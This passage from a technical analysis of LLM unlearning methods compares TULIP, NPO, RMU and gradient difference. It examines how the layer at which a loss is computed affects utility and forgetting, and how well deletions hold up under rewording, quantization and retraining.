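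Losses of this kind already existed. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) used ROME to delete facts from GPT-J, with a loss computed from logit lens probabilities in several layers as well as at the output. One version of the loss spread the probability as evenly as possible over the vocabulary. The lens could still find 2% of the answers deleted this way, compared with 22% when the loss only lowered the answer's probability at the output. This version also did slightly less damage to neighbouring facts, changing accuracy on them by 6.3 points instead of 8.7.

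ROME edited the same layer in both cases, so this improvement did not come from editing different layers. But reworded prompts brought back 28% of the deleted answers, compared with 23% for the simpler loss. The model may still be able to produce an answer that no longer appears in the lens.

### Loss type and loss location as separate causes

Each row of the transfer table keeps the same type of loss but changes its location. Moving the loss raised utility by 0.147 for gradient difference and by 0.086 for NPO, far more than the variation between runs of about 0.01. Penalising the answer's probability therefore does not inevitably cause the poor utility of these methods. RMU already acted at an inner layer and had almost no utility left to gain.

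Within each per-token column, the location stays the same and the loss changes. Utility hardly varies, from 0.937 to 0.945, but forget quality ranges from 0.00012 to 0.997. The label "output-level" had combined location and type of loss. In this experiment, location mostly determined the side effects, while the type of loss still made a large difference to forgetting.

Moving a loss to an inner layer also prevents its forgetting gradient from changing later layers, so either the new location or the protection of later layers could explain the gain in utility. Computing the loss at the output but blocking its updates to the layers after each token's boundary could separate these explanations. The retain term probably stayed at the output, in which case the late layers were trained only on retain data, which could itself have improved utility.

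The gains in forgetting are less certain than those in utility. NPO's rise from 0.394 to 0.545 is within the variation between runs, since its usual version averaged 0.24 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.17. Gradient difference's p-value rose by a factor of more than 30,000, but only to 0.00012, so the test still easily distinguishes the model from a retain model.

Forget quality also falls if a method suppresses the answer too strongly, because a retain model doesn't give the answer an unusually low probability. Moving a loss could therefore improve both scores just by making the edit weaker. The moved losses may also have needed different settings. RMU's steering coefficient, for example, has to suit the norm of the hidden states, which varies between layers.

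TULIP does better than the moved losses partly because its loss suits the way the layer is chosen. The logit lens places the boundary where the state becomes aligned with wₜ, and TULIP's loss removes that alignment. RMU or NPO might work better a few layers earlier or later, but Kim and colleagues ran the offset test only with TULIP's loss.

The high utility scores also cover a limited range of behaviour. One of their three parts is the retain set, which is also training data. Unrelated prompts, such as the instructions that exposed the side effects of some RMU directions, might reveal differences that these scores miss.

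### Rewording, rounding and retraining

The layer sweep, the offset test and the transfer test each used a single run with seed 0, which Kim and colleagues also used to choose each method's settings. TULIP's forget quality was 0.997 in that run but averaged 0.89 over three runs. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the pattern holds in much larger ones.

TULIP held up well when the questions were reworded, with a forget quality of 0.81. It also held up when the weights were rounded to 8 bits, but at 4 bits its score fell from 0.89 to 0.30, while LUNAR's fell only from 0.54 to 0.45. Kim and colleagues suggest that a change along a single direction is too localized to withstand coarse rounding. Yet Shen and colleagues attribute LUNAR's resistance to rounding to its large changes in a small set of weights, which is also a form of localization. The size of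 the weight changes may explain both results, since rounding can erase many small changes more easily than a few large ones.

Kim and colleagues did not report whether the forgotten answers return after further training, the test that exposed surviving knowledge in several earlier methods. Success with a loss based on the logit lens does not guarantee that the answers will stay forgotten. When Song and colleagues trained models to score well on J-Access, a related measure, more of the forgotten facts came back after retraining. It would also be useful to graft the unlearned model's states into the retain model, which could reveal an answer that the logit lens no longer detects.
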